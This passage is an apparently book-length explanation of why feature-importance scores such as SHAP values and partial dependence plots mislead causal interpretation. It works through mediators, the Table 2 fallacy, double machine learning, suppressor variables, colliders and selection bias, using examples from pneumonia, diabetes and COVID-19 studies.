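Raising $X$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit on average. But $X$ adds no information about $Y$ beyond what $M$ provides, so the best linear model gives $M$ a weight of 1 and $X$ a weight of 0. The partial dependence curve of $X$ is flat, its marginal Shapley value is zero, and shuffling $X$ does not increase the error. Its conditional Shapley value is $x/2$, half the true effect, because $X$ gets credit only in the ordering where it comes before $M$. Retraining the model without $M$ gives $X$ a weight of 1.

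The zero is correct for the feature's direct effect, which is the effect that remains when the mediators stay as they are. The total effect includes everything that follows from changing the feature. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove in *Causal Dependence Plots* that a partial dependence plot always shows a direct effect of this kind on the model's output, because it leaves every other input at its observed value.

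The two effects can have opposite signs. In a simulation by Loftus and colleagues, parental income $P$ raises school funding $F$, and both affect the average starting salary $S$ of a school's graduates:

$$F = 2P^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad S = F - P^2 + \text{noise}$$

Moving $P$ from 0 to 1.5, the top of its range, directly lowers the salary by 2.25. But it also raises the salary by 6.75 through better funding, so the total effect is an increase of 4.5. A perfect model of $S$ would have a falling partial dependence curve for parental income, and a reader might conclude that having richer parents lowers graduates' salaries.

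In this simulation, Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest. Its partial dependence curve for parental income rose, so it got even the direct effect wrong. This is probably because income almost determines funding, so the training data contain hardly any rich families with poorly funded schools. A forest can then predict well even if it attributes some of funding's effect to income.

To show total effects, Loftus and colleagues let the mediators change along with the feature when they run the predictive model. This requires a causal model of how the inputs affect each other, but not of how they affect the outcome. If the predictive model is wrong about the outcome, their plots will be wrong too.

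Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in the Boston data. Houses farther from the city's employment centres are more expensive, but in the random forest, greater distance lowers the predicted price when everything else stays the same, mostly for houses very near the centres. Their explanation is that people will pay to live near work, but central districts have disadvantages such as more crime. If nothing else affects both location and price, the raw association is the better guide to location's overall effect on prices, because controlling for everything else gives that effect the wrong sign.

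### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists know this problem from ordinary regression. Medical papers often have a second table that lists the adjusted effect of every variable in a model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) shows that the numbers in such a table can measure different kinds of effect, even if the model is correct. Its example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke over ten years. Age affects smoking, both affect the risk of infection, and all three affect the risk of stroke. The model includes age and smoking because both confound the effect of HIV.

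| Variable | What its coefficient measures in the joint model | Inputs that give its total effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | HIV, smoking, age |
| Smoking | Direct effect, leaving out what acts through HIV | Smoking, age |
| Age | Direct effect, leaving out what acts through smoking or HIV | Age |

Readers tend to take all three as total effects and may then rank them. The ranking would understate the effect of age, because the model attributes part of that effect to smoking and HIV.

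Confounding can also distort some coefficients more than others. Westreich and Greenland add an unrecorded variable that affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient stays correct, because every path from the new variable to HIV runs through smoking, which the model includes. The smoking coefficient is now wrong. So is the age coefficient, because smoking has become a collider between age and the unrecorded variable. The model is still good for estimating the effect of HIV on stroke, which is what the researchers built it to do.

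A bar chart of feature importance is a table of this kind, usually with more rows and no main variable for which the others were chosen. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* attributes the problem to adjusting every variable for the same set of others in one model, although a confounder for one feature may be a mediator for another. According to *Reflection on modern methods*, which compares models for prognosis with models for intervention, estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model. In a model with dozens of inputs, features late in the causal order are the most likely to be credited with their total effect, while much of the effect of early causes such as age, poverty or a gene is attributed to their consequences.

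### Double machine learning

If the question is about one particular feature, and the data include its confounders, an analyst can estimate its effect directly instead of reading it from a predictive model. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed a method for doing this with random forests, neural networks and other flexible models. In its basic form it assumes that

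$$Y = \theta D + g(Z) + \varepsilon, \qquad D = m(Z) + V$$

where $D$ is the feature of interest, $\theta$ is its effect, and $Z$ contains the confounders. The functions $g$ and $m$ may be complicated, and nobody needs to know their form in advance. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the values of $D$ and $Z$, which rules out hidden confounders.

The estimated effect of $D$ is biased if we estimate $g$ with a machine learning model, subtract it from the outcome, and measure how the remainder varies with $D$. Flexible models need regularization, a preference for simpler predictions that stops them from fitting noise, but it also makes them miss some of the confounders' influence. That influence stays in the remainder and is wrongly attributed to $D$, because $D$ is correlated with the confounders.

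Double machine learning reduces this error by adding a second prediction. One model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and another predicts the feature from them. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual values, which leaves the parts of the outcome and the feature that the confounders cannot predict. The analyst then fits a line to these two parts, which should be associated if the feature has an effect.

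In the example where $W = U + e_1$ and $Y = U + e_2$, the true effect of $W$ on $Y$ is zero. If the data now include $U$ but both models capture only 90% of its influence, the obvious approach reduces the outcome to $0.1U + e_2$, which has a slope of 0.05 on $W$. Double machine learning also reduces the feature to $0.1U + e_1$, and the slope falls to about 0.01. The error is smaller because it now depends on the product of the two models' errors, $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$.

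Chernozhukov and colleagues also split the data. They train the two models on one part, calculate the remainders on the other, then swap the parts and average the results. Without this step, a model that has partly memorised the outcomes would leave remainders related to its own mistakes. In their simulation with random forests, the obvious estimate was far too high on average, while the double machine learning estimate centred on the true value.

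### The subscription data

The simulated subscription service includes an example of each of these problems. Dillon and colleagues wrote the simulation, so they can explain why the scores for advertising, discounts and reported bugs were misleading.

Advertising has observed confounders. The company in the simulation spends more on customers who use the product a lot or have recently had an upgrade, and both of these make renewal more likely. Both are also inputs to the model, and advertising affects none of the other inputs. By the back-door criterion, the partial dependence of a perfectly fitted model on advertising would therefore be flat. The actual curve is not flat because of how the model was fitted. Dillon and colleagues used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and favours simple models. This regularization encourages the model to use advertising spend, because it summarises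 two real causes in one number.

Double machine learning corrects this. With the other seven features as controls, it finds no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85), even though very little of the variation in spending is independent of its causes. Apart from a bonus for recent upgrades, the simulation sets each customer's advertising spend to their usage times a random number between 0.90 and 0.99, and only that random number separates spending from its causes. If the company had followed an exact formula, no method could have distinguished the effect of advertising from the effects of those causes.

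Double machine learning fails for discounts because the company does not record how much each customer needs the product. Customers with little need are less likely to renew, and the sales staff offer them larger discounts to keep them. The method therefore estimates a large negative effect, although discounts slightly increase renewals. Customer need is also a hidden confounder for the number of reported bugs, because customers who need the product are more likely to report the bugs they encounter and more likely to renew. Encountering a bug makes renewal slightly less likely, but the data contain only the reports.

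Sales calls are a case of mediation. A call leads to further interactions with the customer, and the model has both as inputs. In the simulation's code, each call adds 0.005 directly to the score that determines renewal, another 0.015 through the interaction it creates, and about 0.018 by increasing the customer's need for the product. SHAP gives most of the credit to interactions and understates the effect of calls. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. Double machine learning also understates the effect if the analyst controls for interactions, because it then measures only the effect that bypasses them.

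Whether to include a correlated variable therefore depends on the direction of causation, which the correlation does not show. Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to include the variable when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder tends to produce spurious effects, while including a mediator tends to hide or divide real ones. This advice is reasonable if the variable is either a confounder or a mediator, but it can backfire if the variable is a collider.

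The recommended remedy for hidden confounders is randomization. The company could offer discounts of random size to some customers. When it cannot assign a treatment at random, it may be able to encourage the treatment at random, for example by emailing randomly chosen customers to suggest that they try a new feature. Under further assumptions, comparing customers who did and did not get the email gives information about the feature's effect.

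### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned simple rules from the data, including that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The researchers had also trained neural networks, which were more accurate, but decided against using them because the networks had surely learned the same pattern and might contain others that nobody could see.

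Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few curves for pairs of features, so that doctors can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than random forests, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause.

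Intensive care is a mediator rather than a confounder, since patients get it partly because they have asthma. A confounder would have to affect whether a patient has asthma, and intensive care comes afterwards. In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) mentions another possible mediator: people with asthma often go to a doctor sooner.

A hypothetical example shows how such a mediator can reverse the sign. In it, 90% of patients with asthma and 10% of other patients go to intensive care, selected at random within each group.

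| | Ordinary care | Intensive care | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with asthma | 20% | 6% | 7.4% |
| Deaths without asthma | 12% | 4% | 11.2% |

Asthma makes death more likely under either kind of care, but patients with asthma die less often overall because most of them get the better treatment. If nothing else differs between the groups, the negative association is the total causal effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing policy. According to the abstract of the AAAS talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, patients with asthma have lower risk, but only if they get quick and aggressive treatment.

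The score therefore describes past patients accurately, but it is dangerous to use when deciding whom to send home. The hospital wants to know the risk if it sends a patient home, which is 20% in the table. The model would predict 7.4%, and if the hospital acted on that figure, it would withdraw the treatment that made the figure low. The listed features of the pneumonia dataset do not include intensive care, so the model could not hold care constant. Even with that information, there might be too few asthma patients in ordinary care to learn from, and the severity of the illness would confound the comparison between intensive and ordinary care.

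Caruana and colleagues suggest that experts correct the model by deleting the curve for asthma or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This works only for problems that somebody notices. Asthma stood out because doctors already knew it is dangerous for patients with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading any of the curves causally, because adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining the model may change a curve.

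### Scores for the confounders themselves

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, May 2026) applies Shapley values to confounding itself rather than to a model's output. Given a treatment that some people received and others did not, the method estimates how much each recorded variable contributes to the error in a naive comparison of the two groups.

For any set $S$ of variables, the confounding bias $b_S$ that remains after adjusting only for $S$ is the difference in outcomes between treated and untreated people who have the same values on $S$, minus the average treatment effect after adjusting for all the variables. The Shapley formula uses $v(S) = -E[b_S]$, so a variable's score is the average amount by which including it reduces the bias. The scores add up to the difference between the raw comparison and the fully adjusted one.

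In the intensive care example, the raw difference of 18 points between patients with and without the drug is entirely bias, and adjusting for severity removes it. If the data also contain an unrelated variable, such as the day of the week, severity gets a confounding score of 18 and the day gets 0. A gene that strongly affects survival, but is unknown to the doctors and unrelated to severity, would be important in a model that predicts death, but its confounding score would be zero. A variable that affects who gets the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome also causes no confounding. However, its score may not be exactly zero, because adjusting for it can change the bias that a missing confounder leaves. In a simulation with four variables, the variable of this kind scored close to zero.

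Brockschmidt and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 17 variables. The five that were confounders ranked in the top five places across ten repetitions. In a randomized trial of HIV drugs, where no confounding should exist, all the scores were close to zero. When they altered the treatments and outcomes to introduce confounding, the method identified the variables responsible. In an observational study of heart catheters in intensive care, the method identified a severity-of-illness score as a confounder, which is medically plausible, and gave the patient's ID number a score close to zero. This is a weaker test than the others because nobody knows the true confounding in that study.

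A variable with a score of zero can still affect the bias, because it can increase the bias in some combinations of variables and reduce it in others, and these contributions may cancel. The method also treats the fully adjusted estimate as the truth, which is correct only if the data include enough variables to remove all confounding. If the subscription company used the method to compare customers who did and did not get a large discount, the fully adjusted estimate would still contain the bias from customers' unrecorded need for the product. The method would divide only the rest of the bias among the recorded variables.

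## Colliders and suppressor features

The best possible model for a target can give a large weight to a feature that is independent of that target. This happens when the feature contains information about the noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain it with two sensors that record brain activity. The target $y$ is 1 or −1, depending on which of two experimental conditions a person is in. The first sensor picks up the brain's response to the condition, but also a strong disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat. The second sensor picks up only the heartbeat:

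$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

The second sensor is useless by itself, because the heart beats the same way in both conditions. The first is unreliable, because a reading of 1.5 could come from $y = 1$ with a disturbance of 0.5, or $y = -1$ with a disturbance of 2.5. But $x_1 - x_2 = y$, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 is right every time.

Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor because it lets the model suppress the noise in $x_1$. The two weights are equally large, so anyone who reads them as a map of where the brain responds would mark both locations. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

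It is not even clear that the model "uses" the second sensor. Typing a higher value of $x_2$ into the model lowers the output, but when the person's heartbeat actually gets stronger, both sensors register the change and the output stays the same. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues describe an equivalent case in which the output is statistically independent of the suppressor, even though the suppressor has a large weight.

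### The best weights when the noise is only partly known

In practice, a second feature rarely measures the disturbance exactly. Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general case with two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and

$$x_1 = y + h_1, \qquad x_2 = h_2$$

The noise terms $h_1$ and $h_2$ are jointly normal and independent of $y$. They have mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Since $x_2$ consists only of noise, it is independent of the class.

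The best weights follow from estimating $h_1$ and subtracting the estimate. Among cases with a given $x_2$, the average of $h_1$ is $c\,(s_1/s_2)\,x_2$. Subtracting this from $x_1$ gives

$$r = x_1 - c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2 = y + e$$

where $e$ is the part of $h_1$ that $x_2$ cannot predict. Its variance is $s_1^2(1 - c^2)$, which is smaller than the original $s_1^2$ unless $c$ is zero. Because the noise is normal, $e$ is also independent of $x_2$, so $x_2$ has no further information to add once we know $r$. The best rule is therefore to choose class 1 when $r$ is positive and class −1 when it is negative, which means that the optimal weights are proportional to

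$$\left(1,\; -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)$$

Wilming and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which doesn't change any decision. In their example, $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$. Then $c\,s_1/s_2$ is about 1.01 and the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature unrelated to the class gets the larger weight in absolute value.

The weight on $x_2$ improves the predictions a great deal, even though a model with only $x_2$ would be right just half the time. A model that uses only $x_1$ is right when the noise does not push the reading past zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(1/s_1)$, or 86.8%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With both features, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 0.89 to 0.54 and the accuracy rises to 96.9%.

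The sign of the suppressor's weight depends only on how the noise in the two features is correlated. If the correlation is negative, the weight is positive. In another example from the 2013 paper by Haufe and colleagues, the correlation is negative, and the suppressor's weight has the same sign as the informative feature's and is twice as large. Including the suppressor raises the correlation between the model's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92.

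The size of a weight depends partly on the units of measurement. Recording $x_2$ in centimetres instead of metres would divide its weight by 100. If we express each feature in units of its own standard deviation, the weights of 0.70 and −0.71 become 0.94 and −0.50. With a single informative feature, the suppressor's weight is always smaller in magnitude on this scale. This no longer holds when several features share the same disturbance. Suppose two sensors pick up both the brain signal and an equally strong heartbeat, with very little other noise, and a third picks up only the heartbeat. The model averages the first two and subtracts the third. The standardised weights are about 0.71 for each informative sensor and −1 for the suppressor.

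Correlated noise can also leave an informative feature with no weight. Wilming and colleagues consider a second feature that contains a fraction of the signal, $x_2 = \varepsilon y + h_2$. Its best weight is proportional to $\varepsilon s_1^2 - c\,s_1 s_2$, which is zero when $\varepsilon = c\,s_2/s_1$ (about 0.63 with the numbers above). At that value, the feature alone would classify 81% of cases correctly, but the best model gives it no weight because $x_2$ is a scaled-down copy of $x_1$ with added noise.

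### Holding a collider fixed

On a causal graph, both the class and the noise have arrows into $x_1$, so $x_1$ is a collider. A model that has $x_1$ as an input in effect holds it fixed, which makes the class and the noise dependent. At a given $x_1$, if the noise is high, the signal must be low. Since $x_2$ contains information about the noise, it also contains information about the class when $x_1$ is fixed.

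Martin and Haufe give figures for the glucose test in which the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others, and $U$ is other variation with a standard deviation of 10. In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfasts contain 60 g of carbohydrate on average, with a standard deviation of 25 g, and have nothing to do with who has diabetes. Before the test, the probability of diabetes is 15% regardless of what the patient ate. After a reading of 125, it depends heavily on breakfast:

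| Carbohydrate eaten | Expected reading without diabetes | Expected reading with diabetes | Probability of diabetes at a reading of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 93 | 133 | 96% |
| 40 g | 101 | 141 | 47% |
| 60 g | 109 | 149 | 3% |

After a breakfast with 20 g of carbohydrate, a reading of 125 is 32 points above what we would expect without diabetes and 8 points below what we would expect with it. Diabetes is the better explanation, even though most patients don't have it. After 60 g, the reading is closer to what we would expect without diabetes. If we didn't know what the patient ate, the probability of diabetes would be 7%.

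Bayes' rule gives the probability for every combination:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid G, C)}{P(Y=0 \mid G, C)} = 0.4\,G - 0.16\,C - 43.7$$

The best model is therefore a logistic regression with a positive weight for glucose and a negative weight for carbohydrate. At the same glucose reading, each additional gram of carbohydrate lowers the predicted odds of diabetes by about 15%.

The negative scores for carbohydrate do not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe point out that we can tell this only because we know how food, glucose and diabetes are related, which is information the model lacks. If the feature were an unfamiliar protein, the scores would look the same, and it would be much harder to notice that the causal reading was wrong. But some features really do lower risk, so we can't dismiss every negative score in the same way.

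The target doesn't have to be a cause of the collider. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, describe a researcher who wants to predict cancer but doesn't know who smokes. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum. Doctors recommend gum for earaches, which have no connection with smoking or cancer. If earache is the only feature, its importance is zero. If the researcher adds gum chewing, earache becomes important too.

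Suppose, for example, that 20% of people smoke, that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer, and that people chew gum if and only if they smoke or have an earache. The risk of cancer is 2.8% for people with and without earaches. Among gum chewers, however, everyone without an earache must be a smoker and has a risk of 10%, while those with an earache smoke at the same 20% rate as the whole population and have a risk of 2.8%. A model that uses both gum chewing and earaches predicts cancer better than a model that uses only one of them, and it makes earaches look protective.

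For this reason, the SHAP documentation's advice to include a correlated variable when in doubt can lead to wrong causal conclusions. With earache as the only input, the partial dependence curve is flat, which correctly shows that earaches have no effect on cancer. Adding gum chewing breaks one of the conditions for a causal reading, because earaches affect gum chewing. In the example with two noisy features, $x_2$ does not affect $x_1$, but including $x_1$ opens a back-door path from $x_2$ through the shared noise to the class. In both examples, the added input improves the predictions but invalidates a causal reading that was correct without it.

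Collider bias can also reverse the sign of the score for a feature that does matter. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, the patients have fasted, and the features are body mass index (BMI), current glucose level and average blood sugar. A high BMI raises the risk of diabetes and gets a positive score by itself. But BMI and diabetes both affect the two blood measurements. Among patients with the same glucose level, within a certain range, a higher BMI goes with a lower probability of diabetes, because the BMI already accounts for some of the glucose. In the Shapley formula with three features, BMI comes first in only a third of the orderings and follows at least one blood measurement in the rest. Its average contribution across the orderings is negative, which a reader could take to mean that a high BMI protects against diabetes.

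### Where the term comes from

The word "suppressor" comes from psychological testing. As *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991) recounts, Paul Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve predictions if it is correlated with the other predictors. In 1939, Mendershausen had described such variables as "clearing" another variable of a disturbance. Horst later gave the example of tests for pilots. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with how well pilots navigated, but it was correlated with their technical ability scores, which did predict navigation. Adding verbal ability to the model with a negative weight considerably improved the predictions. A plausible reason is that good readers do better on any written test, so subtracting some of the verbal score leaves a better measure of technical ability.

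Later definitions are broader. In 1974, Anthony Conger defined a suppressor as a variable that increases the regression weight of another variable when the model includes it. Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, reports that data analysts today similarly speak of a suppressor effect when adding a variable makes another coefficient larger. By this standard, a confounder can be a suppressor. In the earlier example of a medicine that doctors give in higher doses to sicker patients, including the initial illness changed the weight of the dose from zero to −0.5. The initial illness is a suppressor under the broader definition but not under Horst's, because it is correlated with the later symptoms.

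Martin and Haufe note that some of the older definitions contradict each other, and define suppressors through the causal graph instead. They count any feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider, even if the feature is also associated with the target in another way. BMI is a suppressor by this definition. Haufe and colleagues use the word more narrowly in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, for a variable that is not associated with the target but is related to another variable that is.

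Here, a suppressor is a feature that is independent of the target but improves predictions because it lets the model remove noise from another feature, which is close to Horst's meaning. A feature that improves predictions for a different reason is not a suppressor. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and people flip the switches at random. Neither switch is associated with the lamp by itself, but a model that uses both can predict perfectly whether the lamp is on. The switches are not suppressors, because they cause the light and neither removes noise from the other.

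### Suppressors and instrumental variables

In Horst's example, the test scores come before the navigation they predict, so navigation cannot cause the scores. Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, worked out which causal graphs can produce suppression in such cases. The informative feature $X$, such as the technical score, must share a hidden cause with the outcome, and the suppressor must be connected to $X$ but not to that hidden cause. This makes $X$ a collider again.

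Kim points out that a suppressor of this kind has the same causal structure as an instrumental variable, which is related to a treatment and connected to the outcome only through that treatment. The randomly sent emails that encourage customers to try a new feature are an instrument. If the feature had no effect on renewals, the emails would be independent of renewals and could serve as a suppressor in a model that predicts renewals from feature use. If the feature did have an effect, the emails would still be an instrument, but they would be associated with renewals and so would no longer be a suppressor in the narrow sense.

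Researchers in psychological measurement have long recommended including suppressors in regression models, while causal inference researchers have more recently recommended leaving instruments out. Kim attributes this conflicting advice to the difference between prediction and causal explanation.

The earlier example of a hidden confounder shows how both can be right. In that example, $W = U + e_1$ and $Y = U + e_2$, and $W$ had a weight of 0.5 although changing it does nothing to $Y$. Suppose the data now also include $e_1$, which is independent of $Y$. The model can subtract $e_1$ from $W$ to recover $U$ exactly. Adding this suppressor reduces the variance of the prediction error from 1.5 to 1, but it also raises the weight of $W$ from 0.5 to 1, which doubles the error in the estimated effect of $W$. An analyst who wants to estimate that effect should not simply add $e_1$ as another input.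 Other methods use such a variable as an instrument, which means they look only at the variation in $W$ that it produces. In this example, they would correctly find no effect.

### Suppressors in medicine and photographs

Any measurement with a baseline that varies from case to case can produce a suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can use age to judge whether a reading is high. If 120 is normal at age 40 and 135 is normal at age 70, a reading of 140 is 20 above normal for the younger patient but only 5 above for the older one. Age helps only if the disease depends on the difference from the age-specific baseline. If high blood pressure as such caused the disease, older people would have the disease more often, and age would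 predict it on its own.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case involving sex. A substance in the blood indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but its normal level differs between them. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease, or is at least correlated with it.

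In brain research, the suppressor can be an earlier recording from the same sensor. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus can compare activity after the stimulus with activity before it. Haufe and colleagues explain in the 2013 paper that both periods may get large weights. Someone who interprets those weights as signs of a response would conclude that the brain was responding before the stimulus appeared.

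*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) suggests that in photographs, parts of the background that show the lighting conditions could act as suppressors. Suppose a model must distinguish white pigeons from grey ones. A white pigeon in the shade can look as dark as a grey pigeon in the sun, but the brightness of the pavement shows how much light there was. The model can use the pavement to correct for the lighting, so an importance map may highlight it even though it looks the same behind both kinds of pigeon. According to Haufe and colleagues, weather or an object that partly hides the thing to be classified could have a similar effect.

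Suppressors in real data are unlikely to be perfectly independent of the target, as Wilming and colleagues acknowledge. Many features probably both add some information about the target and remove some noise from other features.

### What happens when developers remove a suppressor

Deleting a feature that a model relies on usually makes the model worse, even if the feature is unrelated to the target. In the example with two noisy features, retraining without $x_2$ lowers the accuracy from 97% to 87%, so the model makes about four times as many errors. In the glucose example, a model without the breakfast data would assign a 7% probability of diabetes to every patient with a reading of 125, including those who ate very little and almost certainly have it.

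Sparse models, which use as few features as possible, don't avoid the problem. Wilming and colleagues note in *Scrutinizing XAI* that a sparse model may also need the suppressor to predict as well as possible.

Deleting a suppressor can also make a model less fair. Suppose the blood marker is 10 in healthy women and 14 in healthy men, the disease adds 4, and 20% of each sex have it. A model that uses both the marker and the patient's sex makes no mistakes. If sex is removed, a reading of 14 could come from a healthy man or an ill woman, and in a population with equal numbers of men and women, healthy men are four times as common as ill women. The most accurate model would therefore classify everyone with a reading of 14 as healthy, and so detect every ill man but miss every ill woman. Haufe and colleagues make the related point that a high importance score for a protected attribute such as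 sex may only mean that the model is removing variation due to that attribute from other features.

Whether a suppressor is safe to use on new data depends on how the data change. If the disturbance disappears from both sensors, the model has nothing to subtract and its predictions don't suffer. *Feature salience* also notes that a model trained to suppress unwanted variation need not do worse on data without the suppressor, and adds that a watermark in an image could be such a suppressor. The risk is greater if the disturbance remains but the suppressor no longer tracks it, perhaps because a technician has moved the second sensor. In the example with two noisy features, if the noise terms keep their size but become uncorrelated, the model subtracts the wrong amount and its accuracy falls to 81%, while a model trained on $x_1$ alone would still be right 87% of the time. Developers who expect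 such a change have a good reason to leave the suppressor out, even though it improves accuracy on the data they have.

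## Selection bias in the dataset

A collider can distort importance scores even if it is not one of the model's inputs. If both a feature and the outcome affect who gets into the dataset, entry is the collider, and everyone in the data has the same value for it. The feature and the outcome are then associated in the records before anyone trains a model. This form of selection bias is also known as Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 for studies of hospital patients.

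Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have a certain trait and 100 have a certain disease. The two are independent, so 10 people have both. A clinic keeps records only of the 190 people who have at least one.

| | People in the records | Of these, with the disease | Disease rate in the records | Disease rate in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 100 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Without the trait | 90 | 90 | 100% | 10% |

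People without the trait were recorded only if they had the disease, so a model with the trait as its only feature will predict a 100% risk for them and a 10% risk for people with the trait. The average prediction is 53%, so the trait gets a Shapley value of −43 percentage points for anyone who has it. But if everyone in the town acquired the trait, about 100 people would still have the disease.

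The partial dependence curve is equally misleading, because the model's output matches the average outcome in the records but not in the town.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a dataset that covers only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict a film's score in the dataset even if it doesn't among all films.

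### Partial selection

Few real datasets leave out a group completely. Suppose the clinic also records some of the 810 people who have neither the trait nor the disease. The disease rate among recorded people with the trait stays at 10%, but the rate among the others depends on how many healthy people the clinic adds:

| Share of people with neither who enter the records | Disease rate without the trait | Odds ratio |
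|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 53% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 18% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 1 |

The odds ratio is the odds of disease with the trait divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no association. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give a general formula for the odds ratio that selection produces when the trait and the disease are independent in the population. It can be written as

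$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}$$

where $s_{11}$ is the probability that someone with both enters the data, $s_{10}$ is the probability for someone with only the trait, $s_{01}$ for someone with only the disease, and $s_{00}$ for someone with neither.

If selection depends on the trait alone or the disease alone, the odds ratio is 1. If it depends on both, the odds ratio is 1 only when their effects on selection multiply. For example, say the chance of entering the dataset is 5% for people with neither, 10% for people with only the trait and 15% for people with only the disease. If people with both have a 30% chance, selection causes no distortion. If their chance is 20%, the odds ratio is 0.67 and the trait looks protective, while at 60% the odds ratio is 2 and the trait looks harmful.

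When the trait does affect the disease, selection multiplies the true odds ratio by the same factor, which can hide the effect. Suppose the trait doubles the risk, so that 20 of the 100 people with it have the disease, compared with 90 of the 900 without it. The clinic records everyone with the trait or the disease, but only 360 of the 810 people with neither. Of the 450 recorded people without the trait, 90 have the disease. That is 20%, the same rate as among people with the trait, so the trait gets a score of zero. If the clinic recorded even fewer of the people with neither, this harmful trait would look protective.

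### Why ordinary tests miss it

Testing each feature separately against the target can expose a suppressor but not selection bias, because the trait and the disease really are associated in the records.

Held-out data from the same clinic don't reveal the bias either. A model that predicts the disease for everyone without the trait is right for 180 of the 190 people in the records, or 95%, and would do about as well on new records collected the same way. In the whole town, it would be right for only 18% of people, while predicting that everyone is healthy would be right for 90%.

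According to *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022), developers want the model to learn $P(Y \mid X)$, but it learns $P(Y \mid X, S = 1)$, where $S = 1$ means that the case entered the dataset. The second quantity is the useful one for some purposes. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model trained on people tested for COVID-19 in London should predict test results well in the north-east of England if similar people get tested there. But the causal reading fails even for the people in the data, because removing the trait would not give any of them the disease.

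### COVID-19 samples

Early in the pandemic, tests were scarce and went mostly to groups such as health workers and people with severe symptoms. Griffith and colleagues examined which characteristics were associated with being tested in UK Biobank, a health study with about 487,000 participants, of whom 1,410 had test data at the time. They found an association for 811 of 2,556 characteristics, including medications, air pollution and psychological measures. Infection also makes a test more likely, so studying only tested people could distort the apparent link between any of these characteristics and COVID-19. The count does not show how many links were distorted, or by how much.

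The estimated association between ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs, and COVID-19 changed with the sample. In early data from a British symptom-tracking app, people who took the drugs had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19. In a later, larger sample from the app, they had about twice the odds. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the drugs looked mildly protective, though there was no clear evidence of an association. Griffith and colleagues consider differences in selection the simplest explanation. People on these drugs may follow their health more closely and so be more likely to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report.

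Griffith and colleagues also examined a report that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19. In a simplified version of that study, 5% of the sample smoked, compared with 27% of the population. They assumed that smoking had no effect and tried many combinations of selection probabilities. In 40% of them, selection alone at least doubled or halved the odds of infection among smokers, so the bias could easily be large enough to explain the report. The 40% depends on which combinations they tried, so it isn't the probability that the report was wrong.

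### Models trained on tested patients

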